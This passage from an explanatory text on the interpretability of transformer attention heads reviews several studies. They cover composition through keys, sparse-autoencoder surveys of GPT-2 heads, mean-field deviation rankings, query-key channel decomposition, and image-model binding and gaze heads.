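On ordinary text the pattern was less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The researchers explained this in three steps:

1. They split the attention score into pairs of features. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key at "a".
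2. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so they searched for heads that attend from "a" to that word.
3. They found one in an earlier layer and checked what it copies. It writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads at "a".

Here the earlier head is a gathering head, the later one is a reading head, and "a" is the summary token between them. Elhage and colleagues call this composition through the keys.

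An attention map couldn't have shown this, because it contains only one number for each pair of positions. The later head's map links "Ivory" to "a", but doesn't show the Zambian features stored at "a". The earlier head's map links "a" to "chikumbuso", but doesn't show what the head copied or whether any later head used it. A researcher with both maps would have had no reason to connect these two links among the many in the passage.

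Luger and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other names. The last column shows how far the attention score of "a" would have to fall to produce each weight if all other positions kept their scores.

| Name in the passage | Attention to "a" | Implied fall in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 | – |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 | 2.9 |
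| Lusaka, the Zambian capital | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| Zambia | 0.08 | 4.3 |

The head attends least when the name matches the Zambian features, as the explanation predicts. But about two thirds of the fall from 0.87 to 0.08, measured in score, also occurs with a typical other country, so only about a third is specific to Zambia. This split is rough because changing the name also changes the scores of other positions.

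The swap changes only which name the head attends from. The evidence for the earlier head comes from its attention and weights; Luger and colleagues didn't remove the head to see whether attention to "a" would fall. They also think suppression is only part of what the later head does, since some of its strongest examples don't involve places.

### Cataloguing all the heads of a model

Case studies like these cover a few heads, which researchers chose partly because they looked interpretable. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) was an early attempt to cover a whole model, and examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

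The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of each layer's heads. Every feature is a direction $d_i$ made of one slice per head, and head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, the researchers inspected the ten features with the largest shares. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single tokens, token pairs and syntax. Features were more abstract in layers 4 to 9, then became less abstract near the output. This agrees with the common view that middle layers integrate context, though the evidence comes from one small, old model.

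Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads they surveyed have several unrelated roles, but that figure depends on what counts as a role. In a two-layer model, their method found hundreds of separate features of the form "'board' comes next by induction", one for each predicted token, although a single operation explains them all. The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku would also seem to have many roles if one listed only its features. The estimate may therefore overstate how often a head performs a different operation rather than the same operation on different content.

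A mean-field measure avoids naming roles. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict what a head would write if it treated every text in an average way. From a large sample of text they compute $W_{st}$, the average attention that token $s$ gives to token $t$ when both are present, and $\mu_t$, the average vector the head copies from $t$. If each token occurs only once in the text, the prediction is

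$$\hat z = \sum_t \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}\, \mu_t$$

and the deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between $\hat z$ and the head's actual output $z$. Suppose a text contains two tokens to which $s$ gives average weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The head should then split its attention two to one, and an even split would count as a deviation. So would copying an unusual vector, such as the Zambian features at "a".

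Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how far each head's outputs for a given token deviated from their average over all texts. The top 20 heads included three induction heads, five name movers or backups, and five heads in layers 1 and 2 that copy a token's absolute position. They also included head 9.8, whose most unusual outputs encoded the document's topic in all eight texts checked. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads ranked near the bottom.

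Adler and colleagues propose that, in general, heads that write information for later use apply the same rule to every text, because it isn't yet clear which information will be needed, while heads that retrieve it behave differently depending on the text. The ranking supports this for induction and for GPT-2's choice between two names, but part of the result comes from the averaging. In any one text, a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on one token. The prediction misses this badly, but the errors cancel over many texts.

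The low-ranking heads also gather only a token's identity or position. A head that collects a latent variable should deviate strongly, because what it writes depends on the wider text. Head 9.8 seems to be one, and the position heads near the top of the ranking don't fit the principle either. A high deviation alone therefore can't identify a reading head.

In the same study, how stable a head's role looked across tasks depended on the method used to pick the head. In Gemma-2-2B, the usual search for function-vector heads ranked the same head, 14.0, first on all six tasks, which included antonyms, capitals and translation. A search based on deviation chose heads in earlier layers, and its choices varied more with the task. The two lists of ten shared only two or three heads. Function vectors built from the usual heads gave the right answer on 91% of capital questions and 47% of past-tense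 questions, while those built from the heads chosen by deviation scored 1% and 96%.

A third approach needs only the weights to find what a head responds to. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i k_i^{\top}$$

The head attends strongly when the current vector lies along $q_i$, the source vector lies along $k_i$, and the singular value $\lambda_i$ is large. A similar split of the output-value matrix gives the directions the head copies. A language model labelled the top three directions of each kind for all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B, based on texts in which those directions were active.

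In layer 11, head 25 has one pair of directions for festivals and seasonal events, and it attends from "pumpkin" to earlier words about Halloween. Setting that pair's $\lambda$ to zero weakened this attention. Another pair responds to places, as in "from" followed by a place name. The analysis can separate two roles within one head and remove one of them, which ordinary ablation can't do.

The labels are less reliable than the directions. Cho and colleagues tested whether the labels could predict where a direction is active, and many scored zero. Labeling tools can also produce plausible labels for random directions. Three directions may also be too few for a head like the answer-selection head, which seems to match many kinds of content in many dimensions.

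Causal head gating instead labels heads by their effect on the task used to fit its gates, so it is more useful than a feature list for finding the heads a prediction depends on. But the labels don't describe what a head computes, and a head that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another.

### Binding, relaying and reading an image

Experiments on models that process images show a clearer division of roles. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Qwen3-VL-8B received a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:".

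The researchers patched activations between runs with different images and questions. If a patch carries a location, the model should answer with the letter at that location in the patched run's image, which is not the correct answer to either question. They found three groups of heads this way.

| Group | Number of heads | Layers | Role | Answers moved to the patched location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
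| Binding heads | 16 | 15 to 21 | At "star", match the word to a panel and store its location | 85.9% |
| Relay heads | 16 | Mostly 19 to 23 | At the colon, collect the location from "star" | 87.5% |
| Gaze heads | 32 | 19 to 34 | At the colon, use the location to find and copy the letter | 74.0% |

The percentages come from patching the outputs of binding heads, the values that relay heads read, and the queries of gaze heads. Patching the same number of random heads in place of the binding or gaze heads almost never had this effect. The layer ranges suggest that the three groups consist mostly of different heads, although the ranges overlap enough that some heads could belong to two groups.

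Further patches showed that the groups are connected. When only the relay heads could read the location that the binding heads had stored, the answer still moved in 89.0% of cases. When the gaze heads kept their original queries, changing the stored location had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence for a chain of writing and reading than the Zambian example, because the researchers changed each link separately. The relay heads both read and write, so the chain doesn't divide neatly into gathering heads and reading heads.

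The binding heads also worked when the question named a colour instead of a shape. When the model had to list several letters, they matched each letter it had just written to its panel, which let the model keep track of its place. To test this, the researchers gave the 16 heads the keys from an image in which the last letter was one panel further right. The model then skipped ahead accordingly in 84.2% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. The heads thus perform the same matching operation on different content in different tasks.

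Gaze heads are less general. Twenty-three of the 32 were also among the top 100 in an earlier study that ranked heads by their attention while a model described comic panels. But when the researchers looked for heads that retrieve a shape or a drawn object instead of a letter, they found a partly different set.

### Attention to a pattern without storing it

A consistent attention pattern doesn't guarantee a matching function. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". The latent variable is the abstract pattern AAABAAAB.

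The study looked for heads whose outputs resemble human brain activity on the same task. Many of the most similar heads had one of two attention profiles. Novelty heads attend to the element that occurs only once, and repetition heads attend to the repeated ones. The researchers stress that these names describe what the heads attend to, not established functions.

Novelty heads mattered relatively little. Removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B, about 16% of its heads, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. Removing novelty heads was also less harmful than removing random ones on seven of eight other tasks.

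Repetition heads looked more like heads that gather context. Across the model, heads with a stronger repetition profile also tended to represent the abstract pattern better, in a form shared by English words, German words and symbols. The median layer was 28 for the 130 strongest repetition heads and 33 for the 150 heads that represented the pattern best. One could reasonably infer that the repetition heads collect evidence for the pattern and pass it on.

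Removing those 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later heads' outputs every time. A classifier might score 100% even if some information about the pattern were lost, but a separate measure of how consistently the later heads represent the pattern across formats didn't fall either. Therefore, either the repetition heads help with the task in some way other than supplying this representation, or the remaining 4,990 heads can supply it without them.
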